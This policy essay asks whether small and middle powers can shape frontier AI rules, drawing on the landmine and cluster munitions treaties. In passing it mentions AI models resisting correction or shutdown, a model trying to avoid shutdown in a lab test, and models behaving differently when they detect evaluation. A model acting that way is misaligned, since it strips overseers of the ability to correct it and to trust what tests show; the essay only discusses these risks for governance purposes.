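# Can small and middle powers shape international rules on advanced AI?

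## The states, the technology and what would count as success

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write software, carry out research tasks and answer questions in most subjects. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them. People in nearly 150 countries use AI, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026), and the risks also extend well beyond the two countries that build the models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) lists help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and behaviour that resists correction or shutdown. A model acquires these capabilities when its developer trains it, and every product that other firms build on the model inherits them.

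States other than these two have no direct say in that training. Some have tried to influence it through international rules, most recently with "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which the leaders of Norway and Finland launched on 21 September 2026. As precedent, they can point to several weapons treaties that smaller states have proposed, drafted or pushed through since the late 1950s, sometimes against the wishes of the largest military powers. It is unclear how far this record applies to AI.

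### Great, middle and small powers

A great power is a state whose military and economic weight lets it ignore most outside pressure. In AI there are two, the United States and China. Weapons diplomacy has a longer list: the Soviet Union and then Russia belong on it, and Britain and France, with nuclear arsenals and permanent seats on the UN Security Council, have often sat on the great-power side of the table. Neither has that standing in AI. (Google's DeepMind laboratory has its headquarters in London, but its owner is American.)

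A middle power has significant diplomatic, economic or technical influence but cannot set international rules alone. Canada, Norway, South Korea and Brazil are common examples. A small power has few economic or military resources, and any influence it has comes mainly from its vote, expertise, reputation and the coalitions it joins.

Scholars disagree about which states count as small or middle powers. As Schwab and colleagues note, some sort states by military and material strength, others by regional influence, conduct in international bodies or how a government describes itself, and these measures produce different lists. Norway is small by population, with fewer than six million people, but its long record of peace mediation and very large state investment fund make it a middle power on other measures.

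Writers on AI often use "middle power" more narrowly, for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues reject wealth as the criterion because it would exclude Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in the study's sample. They define an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but still influences how others deploy, buy and regulate frontier models. They count a company as a frontier developer if it has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold taken from a 2025 Californian law. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada both train general-purpose models, but outside estimates put both companies below that threshold.

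Tran (2026) gives size even less weight in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, which uses South Korea, Singapore and India as cases of "technological swing states". Tran argues that their influence comes from their position between the United States and China. Washington and Beijing cannot easily verify each other's claims about AI, so a technically competent state with ties to both can offer to test, certify or mediate. Older definitions would be unlikely to group Singapore, a city-state, with India, the world's most populous country and a nuclear power.

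### Who builds frontier AI

Training a frontier model takes a great deal of compute, the computing power that comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates from customs and production records that 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The American share is still rising and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese press report on the same research (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China has about 18% of the total number of chips, but many of them are less powerful.

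That leaves roughly 18% of the compute for all other countries combined, which is more than China has. But no single government controls that share, and the country where a chip is located does not necessarily control it. Epoch AI also estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and these companies run data centres in many countries.

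Investment follows a similar pattern. Private investors put about $286 billion into American AI in 2025 and a reported $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, according to Stanford University figures cited in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). The Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed funding, so the true gap is narrower than 23 to one. Everyone else works on a smaller scale. In July 2026, for example, the European Commission opened a tender for up to seven very large AI data centres, offering up to €10 billion of public money and hoping for €20 billion or more from private investors. The same five American companies expect to spend over $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI.

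Finished models are spread a little more widely across countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes 50 of the notable models of 2025 to the United States, 30 to China and five to South Korea, with one each for Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. South Korea's science ministry, as cited by Brookings, reports higher totals for the same year, with 59 for the United States, 35 for China and eight for South Korea. However, "notable" is a looser standard than "frontier" and includes models that are historically interesting or highly cited.

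The top-scoring AI models are American. In late October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) scored leading models on a composite of nine tests. Anthropic and OpenAI held the first five places, with a best score of 58, and Google came next at 50. The best open-weight model, meaning one whose developer publishes its weights (internal parameters) so that anyone can run it, was Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 46. Moonshot had not yet released the weights, and the best model already available for download scored 32.

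How far China trails is harder to establish, and estimates changed during 2026. In April the US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In July Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which overtook one of Anthropic's recent flagships in a ranking based on users' votes, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking tasks. By late November Kimi K3 was 22nd in the users' ranking and no Chinese model was in the top 20, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. When Artificial Analysis switched to a new set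 in October, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model went from three points to 12. China is clearly second, but whether it is a few months behind or most of a year depends on the task.

Other states therefore depend on foreign AI, and in June 2026 they saw that their access could be cut off. Anthropic had just extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) recounts that less than two weeks later, the US government directed the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, its more limited public version. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until Washington lifted the order. The United States also depends on other states at a few points in the supply chain, since one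 Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

### How an international rule comes to exist

The quickest instrument is a political declaration, which governments endorse without accepting any legal duty. It needs no parliamentary approval and can be ready in weeks. The September 2026 call is also non-binding. A UN General Assembly resolution carries more formal weight because all 193 member states have an equal vote, but on matters such as weapons or technology it is only a recommendation. The Security Council can bind every state, but any of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto a decision.

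A treaty creates legal duties only for states that consent to them. Governments first negotiate a text, then adopt it by vote or by consensus. Under a consensus rule, any one state can block adoption by objecting. A state that then signs the treaty declares its intention to join and, under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, takes on a fairly weak duty to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Full obligation comes with ratification, a state's formal consent to be bound, and many governments that sign never ratify. In many countries ratification requires a vote in parliament; in the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must agree.

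Even a ratified treaty has no force until it meets its own condition for entry into force, usually a set number of ratifications. Some treaties also require ratification by particular named states. This ensures that the treaty takes effect only if the important states have joined, but it also lets any one of them block it. States can also withdraw from a treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows withdrawal on three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006.

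A norm is a shared standard of what states or companies should do, whether or not it appears in a binding treaty. It can shape conduct through habit, reputation and the expectations of buyers and allies. No treaty that the nuclear-armed states have accepted forbids all use of nuclear weapons, yet no state has used one in war since 1945. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), credits a norm for much of that restraint. Others credit fear of retaliation, and the two explanations are hard to separate because both predict that states will not use nuclear weapons.

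AI governance relies heavily on rules without legal force. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22% of the provisions on general-purpose AI in the twenty jurisdictions they studied are in binding law. One practitioner they cite expects "convergence through practice", in which voluntary commitments become common tests, standards and market expectations that work much like regulation. This is a forecast, and a company can drop a voluntary commitment far more easily than a state can leave a treaty.

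### Two traditions, and two theories of why states obey

Most agreements on weapons belong to one of two traditions. The first is arms control, in which great powers negotiate limits on each other to keep a military balance stable or cheap. Under the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles, for example, each side destroyed its ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and let the other's inspectors watch. The agreement depended on reciprocity, and third countries had no part in it.

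Humanitarian disarmament starts from the harm that a weapon does to people. It usually produces a ban open to every state. Smaller states have often led these efforts with campaign groups and the Red Cross, as they did on landmines and cluster munitions. Sponsors of such a ban have no missiles to trade away, so they rely largely on stigma, the damage to a state's reputation from using or making something widely condemned. Stigma can affect even a state that never signed, but states that have the weapon remain free to stay out of the ban.

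An agreement between the United States and China to slow or inspect frontier training would resemble arms control. Efforts that small and middle powers can start without them look more like the second tradition. One complication is that frontier models are also useful commercial products that these powers' own citizens and companies want.

Scholars of international relations disagree about whether the second tradition can work. Realists explain world politics by power and self-interest. John Mearsheimer's "The False Promise of International Institutions" (1994) argues that institutions reflect the distribution of power and have little independent effect on what states do. A realist would predict that serious AI rules will arrive when the United States and China find them useful, and that a text written by other states will be harmless or ignored.

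Constructivists answer that persuasion and reputation can change what a state sees as its interests. The best-known statement of this view is Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink's "International Norm Dynamics and Political Change" (1998), which describes a "norm life cycle" in three stages. First, committed individuals and organisations, called norm entrepreneurs, persuade a few governments to champion a new standard. If enough states adopt it, the norm passes a tipping point and enters a cascade, in which more states join because they want to look legitimate or avoid standing apart, often without much pressure at home. In the last stage, which many norms never reach, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

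Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point for a norm at about a third of all states, which today would mean some 64 governments. They also require, as enthusiasts for coalitions tend to forget, that some of the early adopters be "critical states", without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose. On landmines, a country that neither made nor used the weapon did not qualify. By that standard, the critical states in frontier AI are the United States and China. The theory leaves more room than realism for states to be persuaded, but it does not imply that a norm will succeed just because enough states adopt it.

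### Four tests of success

Counting signatures is a poor way to judge any of this. Four questions do better:

1. Do members obey the rule?
2. Do non-members change their conduct?
3. Did the rule cause the change?
4. Does it reach those who create the danger?

The first test is the easiest to pass and can mislead. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that high compliance often shows only that a treaty required little beyond what its members would have done anyway. The third test takes the most investigation, because it requires estimating what states would have done without the rule.

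Suppose that seventy states ratify a treaty under which no company on their territory may train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations unless independent inspectors oversee the work. All seventy comply from the first day without having to change anything, because none hosts a company with enough chips to train such a model. Two years later a non-member with large data centres introduces its own inspection requirement, so the treaty seems to pass the second test. But the ministry there had drafted the requirement after a hacking scandal, before the treaty talks opened, which puts the third test in doubt. The treaty fails the fourth test completely, because the only three companies that train models of that size do so in two countries that never signed, and no inspector has seen their work.

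The rule could still succeed without either country's signature. If the seventy members also refused to buy any model that had not been inspected, and the three companies let inspectors in to keep those customers, the rule would affect the companies whose models pose the danger.

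## Choosing a rule others will adopt: the landmine ban

An antipersonnel mine is a small explosive device, usually buried or hidden in grass, that goes off when a person steps on it or comes close. Armies lay these mines to slow infantry and to protect the larger mines that stop vehicles. Many stay live for decades after the soldiers have left, killing farmers and children. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, or Ottawa Convention, forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or trade antipersonnel mines. Canada, Norway, Austria, South Africa and several other governments produced it with a coalition of campaigners. The United States, Russia and China have never joined.

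The landmine ban is the strongest treaty precedent for smaller states, and for about 25 years it did well on most of the four tests. In 2025 five European members gave notice that they were leaving.

### From hospital records to a signed treaty

The early evidence came from people who treated the wounded. In 1991 Robin Coupland, a Red Cross surgeon, and his colleague Adriaan Korver published an analysis in the *British Medical Journal* of 757 mine patients from two war hospitals. People who had stepped on a buried mine lost a foot or a leg, and they needed more operating time and blood than the other patients. Bystanders had fragment wounds all over the body. People who had picked up a mine had severe hand and face injuries.

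Rae McGrath, a former British soldier who had founded a mine clearance charity, worked on *The Coward's War* (1991), a study of Cambodia by Asia Watch and Physicians for Human Rights. The study estimated that one in every 236 Cambodians was an amputee. The UN estimated at the time that a mine costing as little as $3 to make could cost several hundred dollars to remove.

In October 1992, six organisations, including groups of doctors, deminers and Vietnam veterans, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. According to the campaign's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), all six had seen the effects of mines where they worked and concluded that only a complete ban would solve the problem.

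In 1995 and 1996, governments met in an existing forum, the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, to tighten its protocol on mines. But they worked by consensus, and according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), the states that used mines most would accept only modest limits. The amended protocol of 3 May 1996 still allowed antipersonnel mines but required them to be detectable. Mines scattered by aircraft or artillery had to self-destruct, and longer-lived ones had to be inside marked and guarded areas. States could delay complying with some of these requirements for nine years.

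Five months later, Canada hosted a strategy meeting in Ottawa with 50 states and 24 observers. At the end, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return within fourteen months to sign a treaty banning landmines. Most delegations had no warning, and there was no agreed text. The invitation set a deadline and changed who took part, since governments had to endorse the aim of a ban before they could participate fully in the final talks.

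Austria wrote the first drafts of the treaty, and meetings in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels built support during the first half of 1997. Television coverage of Diana, Princess of Wales, walking through a partly cleared minefield in Angola that January also helped. In May a new British government took office and backed the ban.

The final talks opened in Oslo on 1 September 1997. The United States had joined only weeks before. Its conditions were an exception for the Korean peninsula, permission to keep the antipersonnel mines that it packaged with anti-tank mines, a delay of up to nine years, and a right to withdraw when a member's supreme national interests were at stake. Some American allies looked for a compromise that would bring in the world's strongest military. But an exception for Korea would have invited other armies with difficult borders to ask for one, and the campaign was lobbying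 hard against any loophole. The conference refused, the Americans withdrew their proposals, and delegates adopted the treaty on 18 September.

On 3 and 4 December, 122 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa. By then the campaign and its coordinator, Jody Williams, had won the Nobel Peace Prize. The treaty would take effect once any 40 states had ratified it. It entered into force on 1 March 1999, faster than any other multilateral arms treaty, according to Canada's Library of Parliament, as cited by Global Rift.

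### Why so many governments could accept the rule

The rule was easy to state. Members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep or transfer antipersonnel mines, apart from a small number for training deminers. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their own land within ten, though the clearance deadline can be extended. The treaty allows no reservations, so every member has the same duties.

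The treaty defines a banned mine by what sets it off. A mine is illegal if a person's presence, proximity or contact makes it explode, but the same charge is legal if a soldier watches the ground and fires it by remote control. South Korea makes directional mines that can work either way, and its officials told the campaign's researchers that it produces only the soldier-fired version. A few devices are borderline, but an inspector who finds a crate of pressure-triggered mines in a depot can tell they are banned without weighing intentions or calculating thresholds.

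Nobody disputed the harm or its cause either. Mines injured people directly, and the victims could speak for themselves. Tun Channareth, a Cambodian who had lost both legs, travelled to conferences with the campaign and was still lobbying diplomats in Geneva in June 2025.

Most armies could give up antipersonnel mines without losing much. A Red Cross study, *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?* (1996), examined 26 conflicts since 1940 and found none in which the mines had played a major part in the outcome. In April 1996 fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, the coalition commander in the 1991 Gulf War, urged President Clinton in an open letter to support a ban. Mines were also cheap, so few companies or workers depended on them. Canada had only 92,551 mines and destroyed them all before the signing.

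Perhaps most importantly, a country could benefit from the ban without waiting for the largest military powers to join. When Mozambique cleared its fields, farmers there could use them whether or not Russia had signed. Affected members could also ask for help paying for clearance. Global funding for mine clearance and related work reached $1.07 billion in 2024, and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines names the United States, a non-member, as one of the three largest donors.

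### What changed inside and outside the treaty

Members have mostly done what they promised. By late 2025, 94 had destroyed their entire stockpiles, totalling more than 55 million mines. Another 67 confirmed they had never held any except for training. Thirty-two members have cleared every known minefield on their territory, most recently Croatia in March 2026. In 2025, deminers cleared 163 square kilometres and destroyed 115,000 antipersonnel mines, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026).

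Not every member has complied. Greece should have destroyed its stockpile by March 2008 but still had 261,347 mines when it last reported. Ukraine's deadline was June 2010, and it has more than 3.3 million left. Clearance is also slow. Of the 32 members with current clearance deadlines, 26 have been clearing mines for 20 years or more. In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia, also a member, of laying new mines along their disputed border. Cambodia replied that the mines were old. A British mine expert who examined photographs judged that they had been in the ground for a few months at most.

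The record is more mixed among states outside the treaty. More than 50 states once produced antipersonnel mines, and up to 40 have stopped, including four that never joined. In 2025 the International Campaign to Ban Landmines still listed twelve producers, all non-members, but found signs of active production or development in only four: India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea.

International trade in landmines nearly disappeared. At least nine countries that are not parties to the treaty, including the United States, Russia and China, adopted formal moratoriums on exports. From 1999, when the campaign began its annual reports, until November 2024, it did not conclusively document any transfer between states, though it suspected some. Between 2002 and 2004, for example, deminers in Afghanistan found hundreds of Iranian mines stamped 1999 and 2000, after Iran claimed to have stopped exporting.

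Nearly all of the reported fall in non-members' stockpiles comes from a revised figure for China. The campaign estimated those stockpiles at about 160 million mines in 1999 and puts them at possibly less than 50 million today. The earlier total included an estimate of 110 million for China, which told the campaign in 2014 that it had fewer than five million. Nobody outside China knows how much of the difference is due to destroyed mines and how much to a bad first estimate, or whether China counts mines packed inside artillery shells and rockets one by one. The fall is therefore weak evidence that states outside the treaty gave up more mines than its members did.

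Casualties are the most important measure and the hardest to interpret. The campaign's researchers recorded more than 9,000 people killed or injured in 1999 and about 3,300 in 2013, the lowest year. New wars then pushed the count above 8,600 in 2016. It was 7,073 in 2020 and 4,710 in 2022, then rose to 5,757 in 2023 and 6,279 in 2024. These totals miss some victims, and they include casualties from other unexploded munitions and from improvised mines built by armed groups. Improvised mines caused 2,077 of the casualties in 2024. Factory-made antipersonnel mines, the kind governments agreed to give up, caused 1,540, about three times as many as in 2020.

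The three largest military powers outside the treaty behaved very differently. The United States acted almost like a member for long periods. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that after the treaty opened, the country used antipersonnel mines only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and neither made new ones nor transferred any until 2024. In June 2014 the Obama administration formally ended production and, as Just Security reported, announced that it was looking for ways that would "ultimately" let the country join.

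China has kept its export moratorium and destroyed some of its stock. It is still listed as a producer only because it has not promised to stop production for good. Russia, which has changed least, holds an estimated 26.5 million mines, the largest stock in the world. It has used at least 13 types in Ukraine since February 2022, some made as recently as 2021. In December 2024, 173 states voted for the annual UN resolution on the treaty, and Russia cast the only vote against.

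### Did the ban cause these changes?

A sceptic can explain much of this record without the treaty. On this view, armies would have given up a crude weapon anyway because they were acquiring sensors, precise artillery and other ways to stop infantry. The American moratorium on mine exports began on 23 October 1992, more than five years before states signed the treaty in Ottawa. States that joined early often had few mines or no plans to use them, so their compliance may be weak evidence of the treaty's effect, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom warned.

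Some officers in member states agreed that their forces lost little by giving up antipersonnel mines. In January 2024 the commander of Latvia's armed forces, Leonīds Kalniņš, opposed leaving the treaty. He told Latvian television that other weapons were far more efficient, that mines did little against armoured infantry, and that guarding minefields around the clock would tie up too many people. The Finnish Defence Forces also did not regard antipersonnel mines as a critical capability in 2022.

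However, declining military value does not explain why members paid to destroy 55 million mines, agreed to report on their stockpiles and accepted ten-year deadlines for clearing mined land. An army that no longer wants a weapon can leave it in storage. Finland stayed out until 2012 because its army planned to use mines along the Russian border, but it then joined and had destroyed about a million of them by the end of 2015. Mines also remained useful to some armies. Myanmar's army has used them every year since 1999, and Russia returned to them on a huge scale once it was fighting a long ground war.

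Political scientists who credit the campaign have focused on how it changed the debate. Richard Price's "Reversing the Gun Sights" (1998) argues that campaigners shifted the burden of proof, so that governments had to justify keeping a weapon they had previously treated as ordinary. Adam Bower's *Norms without the Great Powers* (2017) finds that the treaty influenced the conduct of states that never joined, above all the United States. American policy after 1997 partly supports this, because American officials kept explaining why their country could not yet join. A government indifferent to the norm would have had no reason to do so.

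The export figures are the weakest evidence that the treaty had an effect, because most of the change came before it. They are better evidence that the campaign did, since it was already lobbying when Congress passed the moratorium. There is a strong case that the treaty affected stockpiles and mine clearance in member countries. As for the great powers' use of mines, the evidence suggests at most that stigma made restraint somewhat more likely when it already required little sacrifice.

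### The 2025 withdrawals

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty. They argued that the military threat to NATO states bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and their forces needed freedom to choose their weapons. Finland's prime minister followed on 1 April, but said the country faced no immediate military threat. The three Baltic states ceased to be members on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Abramson calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

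The ministers' argument contradicted what some of their own generals had recently concluded. Besides the Latvian assessment, Estonia's commander, Andrus Merilo, had told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that the country could defend itself without leaving the treaty. Three months later his government decided to leave. The threat from Russia had hardly changed, but Donald Trump had returned to the White House and European confidence in American protection had fallen. Those changes may explain the decision better, although the ministers did not cite them. Leaving also signalled to Moscow and to voters at home that the government was serious about defence.

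Finland, Lithuania and Poland, all former members of the treaty, have announced plans to produce mines. Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) puts the Finnish and Polish plans in the millions. Overton (2026), in *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines*, warns of the risk to civilians. Finland plans to acquire about as many mines as it destroyed a decade earlier.

Leaving was lawful under Article 20, which lets any member withdraw if it explains its reasons to the other members and to the UN Security Council. The withdrawal takes effect six months after the notice arrives, but a state that is in an armed conflict when the six months end remains bound until the conflict is over. The drafters wanted the rule to hold in wartime, when armies are most tempted to lay mines. But the clause also gives a state that fears invasion a reason to leave while it is still at peace.

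Ukraine could not withdraw this way because it was already at war. In July 2025 it notified the UN that it was suspending the treaty until the war ended. Its case has moral force because Russia never accepted the ban and uses mines on a mass scale, which Ukraine's foreign ministry says creates "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". About 132,000 square kilometres of Ukraine, more than a fifth of the country, may be contaminated.

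Ukraine's legal basis for suspending the treaty was the article of the Vienna Convention that covers a fundamental change of circumstances. Its government argued that when it joined, it was counting on the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, Britain and the United States had promised not to use force against it. The other members rejected the suspension at their meeting in December 2025. The treaty does not provide for suspension, and it applies "under any circumstances", which include an invasion. There is also evidence that Ukrainian forces have used antipersonnel mines, though how widely is unclear.

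American policy moved in the same direction, after several reversals. Obama's 2014 rules limited American use to the Korean peninsula. Trump cancelled them in January 2020 because, according to the White House, they could put American forces at a severe disadvantage. Biden restored most of the limits in 2022 and then, in November and December 2024, sent antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, breaking the 1992 export moratorium. A memo of 2 December 2025 from the Department of War (2025) cancelled Biden's restrictions. It sets no geographic limits and lets regional commanders authorise the use of mines. It also contradicts the claim that mines have little military value, on the grounds that they protect outnumbered troops, steer attackers into the line of fire and save manpower.

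Even so, the memo permits only mines that self-destruct within 30 days and have a back-up that deactivates them. Part of this requirement comes from the amended protocol of 1996, the weak consensus text that prompted Canada to begin separate talks on a ban. Campaigners were right that the protocol would not end the use of mines. But the United States, the strongest military power, accepted it and still treats it as binding, while it has never been bound by the stronger ban treaty.

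Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 10% more than the year before and the most since 2020, but the treaty withdrawals did not cause these casualties. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes much of the total to Myanmar, with 1,891 casualties, and Syria, with 1,602. Neither country belongs to the treaty, and many of the Syrian victims were civilians returning home after the fall of the Assad government. If Finland or Poland laid new minefields, any effect on casualties would probably appear years later.

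So far, the only states to leave the treaty have been western neighbours of Russia. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined during the same period, leaving 162 members. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in and criticised the departures. Norway and Finland launched their joint call on frontier AI although they were on opposite sides of this dispute. Still, other members reacted mildly. Their final report in December 2025 expressed "regret", and New Zealand, Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama objected that this was too weak.

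At least in Europe, the landmine ban had seemed close to Finnemore and Sikkink's last stage, in which people take a norm for granted. The five governments had condemned Russian mine use and voted for the annual UN resolution shortly before they moved to leave the treaty. Their conduct fits the realist view that states keep such promises while doing so requires little sacrifice. Realism has more difficulty explaining why Norway and many members in dangerous regions stayed. A norm can survive some military pressure, but smaller states should expect support to weaken first among the states most exposed to a rival that never accepted the rule.

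### Which AI rules have the same advantages?

Campaigners on AI have borrowed from the landmine model. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and over 70 organisations issued the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which the Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announced during the opening week of the UN General Assembly. They asked governments to agree on clear and verifiable limits for AI by the end of 2026, now only weeks away. The signatories gave examples of what to prohibit, such as AI control over nuclear weapons, but left the choice to governments. This made the call easy to sign, and it also let ministers welcome it without knowing what their countries would have to give up, whereas the landmine campaign had one demand, which every government knew.

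The table compares four candidate rules with the landmine ban. "Cost" means the burden on those who would have to change what they do. For the AI rules, that burden would fall mostly on actors other than the smaller states that might propose them.

| Rule | Clarity | Visible harm | Cost of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine ban | High: depends on what sets off the mine | Thousands of victims a year | Low for most armies, higher on a hostile border |
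| Incident reporting | Medium: states must define an incident | Some, and reports would document more | Low: staff time and bad publicity |
| Mandatory testing | Medium to low: needs agreed tests and pass marks | Indirect | Moderate: delays and outside access to models |
| No AI control of nuclear launch | High for the decision itself, low for systems that advise | None so far | Low: some nuclear states already accept the principle |
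| Ban on superintelligence | Low: no agreed measure | None so far | Very high for American and Chinese developers |

Incident reporting would require developers to tell a public authority when a model causes serious harm or comes close to doing so. It would not prevent harm by itself, but it is probably the easiest of the four to adopt. The European Union's AI Act and California's 2025 law on frontier models already contain versions of it, and the Californian law generally gives developers 15 days to report. The main difficulty is defining an incident. Helping someone break into a hospital's network clearly counts. It is less clear whether a model's attempt to avoid shutdown in a laboratory test does, and a company that wants to report little will read the definition narrowly.

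Mandatory testing goes further, because a failed test could delay or stop a release. The comparison with mines works badly here, because a depot either contains mines or does not, while a model's score depends on which tests the evaluators choose, how thoroughly they probe the model and whether it behaves differently when it detects a test. A threshold based on training compute, such as the one in the Californian law, gives a clear line for deciding which models to test. However, it does not define a passing result, and it becomes less accurate as developers learn to get more capability from the same amount of compute.

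The ban on AI control of nuclear launch has unusual support from great powers. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The principle can be stated in one sentence, and governments would give up little by accepting it, since no nuclear-armed government is known to want a machine to decide. The uncertainty is about AI's role in the steps before the decision, such as filtering warnings and recommending a response. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. If software had filtered that warning and recommended a response, with minutes to decide, a human would still have had control, but perhaps only formally. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so most supporters of this ban would have nothing to change. The ban also would not affect how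 companies train frontier models, and it would fail the fourth test on the wider dangers from those models.

A ban on superintelligence addresses that danger most directly. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing it until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The demand is simple, but a treaty would need to prohibit something that inspectors could detect before a superintelligence exists. It might prohibit training runs above a certain size, or work on systems that conduct AI research without people. Either rule would be clearer, but would also cover systems that many governments and companies want.

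The landmine ban gave each member safer fields even if other states stayed out, but a superintelligence ban that 190 states obeyed and one developer ignored would give its members very little. A superintelligence ban could also lose members, as the landmine ban did in 2025, when five governments gave up a humanitarian commitment to regain a weapon that some of their own commanders considered unnecessary. A government that believed advanced AI would decide its next war would be much more tempted to leave, and a six-month notice period might be long enough to train a new model.

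For a smaller state that wants agreement soon, incident reporting has the best chance. It could also make later rules easier to adopt by producing a record of specific cases whose causes governments find hard to dispute, as surgeons and deminers did for the landmine campaign. Supporters of a superintelligence ban object that starting with incident reporting may be too slow, because the harm they fear might arrive without a long series of smaller incidents first.

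## Choosing the forum and the voting rule: cluster munitions, the arms trade and autonomous weapons

Once a government has chosen a rule, it has to decide where to negotiate it, because the forum determines which states take part and how many must agree. Canada got the landmine ban by leaving a forum in which any member could block progress. Smaller states later got around a veto in negotiations on cluster munitions and on the arms trade, using a different route each time. On autonomous weapons they stayed in the forum that Canada had left, and after twelve and a half years of talks they have no treaty.

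### What each forum offers

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) covers weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. Governments adopted it in 1980 as a framework to which they can add protocols on particular types of weapon. Its 128 members include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. They decide by consensus, so they can adopt a rule only if the most heavily armed members do not object. In 1995, for example, members banned blinding lasers before armies used them widely, and the United States and China both joined that protocol.

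The drawback is that one member can stop everything, even the adoption of an agenda. Many other international bodies let members settle procedural disputes by majority vote, but the CCW does not. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office argues that consensus in the CCW has shifted "from an aspiration to a requirement without which action is impossible" (quoted in Løvold, 2026, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*). The CCW's last new protocol dates from 2003. The Conference on Disarmament, a separate body of 65 states in Geneva, has not negotiated a treaty since the nuclear test ban of 1996. According to a UN transcript, New Zealand's delegate blamed that body's consensus requirement, which applies "even for procedural matters".

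The UN General Assembly has 193 members and decides important questions by two-thirds of the votes cast and other questions by a simple majority. Abstentions do not count as votes. Although its resolutions are not binding, the Assembly can call a treaty conference, choose the conference's voting rule and approve the finished text for signature. Using the Assembly gives the treaty the UN's standing and brings in the more than 60 UN members that do not belong to the CCW. But the great powers can also attend, bargain for a weaker text and then refuse to join.

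In a stand-alone process, the organisers invite states that already accept the aim, and usually allow a vote. They can work quickly, and opponents have few chances to dilute the text. But the hosts have to find the money and staff themselves, and reluctant governments can decline to attend. Major military powers that never took part can more easily claim that the rule does not apply to them.

### How Norway got a treaty on cluster munitions

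A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small explosives, called submunitions. Many fail to explode on impact and then lie on the ground like landmines. Israel fired an estimated four million submunitions into southern Lebanon during its war with Hezbollah in the summer of 2006, most of them in the last three days. UN deminers thought up to a million had not exploded.

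At the CCW's review conference that November, about 25 states asked for negotiations on a ban, but the United States, Russia, China and others would accept only more discussion. On the last day, 17 November, Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, announced that Norway would hold its own conference.

Forty-nine governments met in Oslo in February 2007, and all but Japan, Poland and Romania endorsed a declaration promising to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. The treaty would ban cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". This wording left open which types were unacceptable, which helped attract governments that hoped to keep some of their weapons. Further meetings followed in Lima, Vienna and Wellington, and states had to endorse the aim in writing before they could take full part in the final talks in Dublin.

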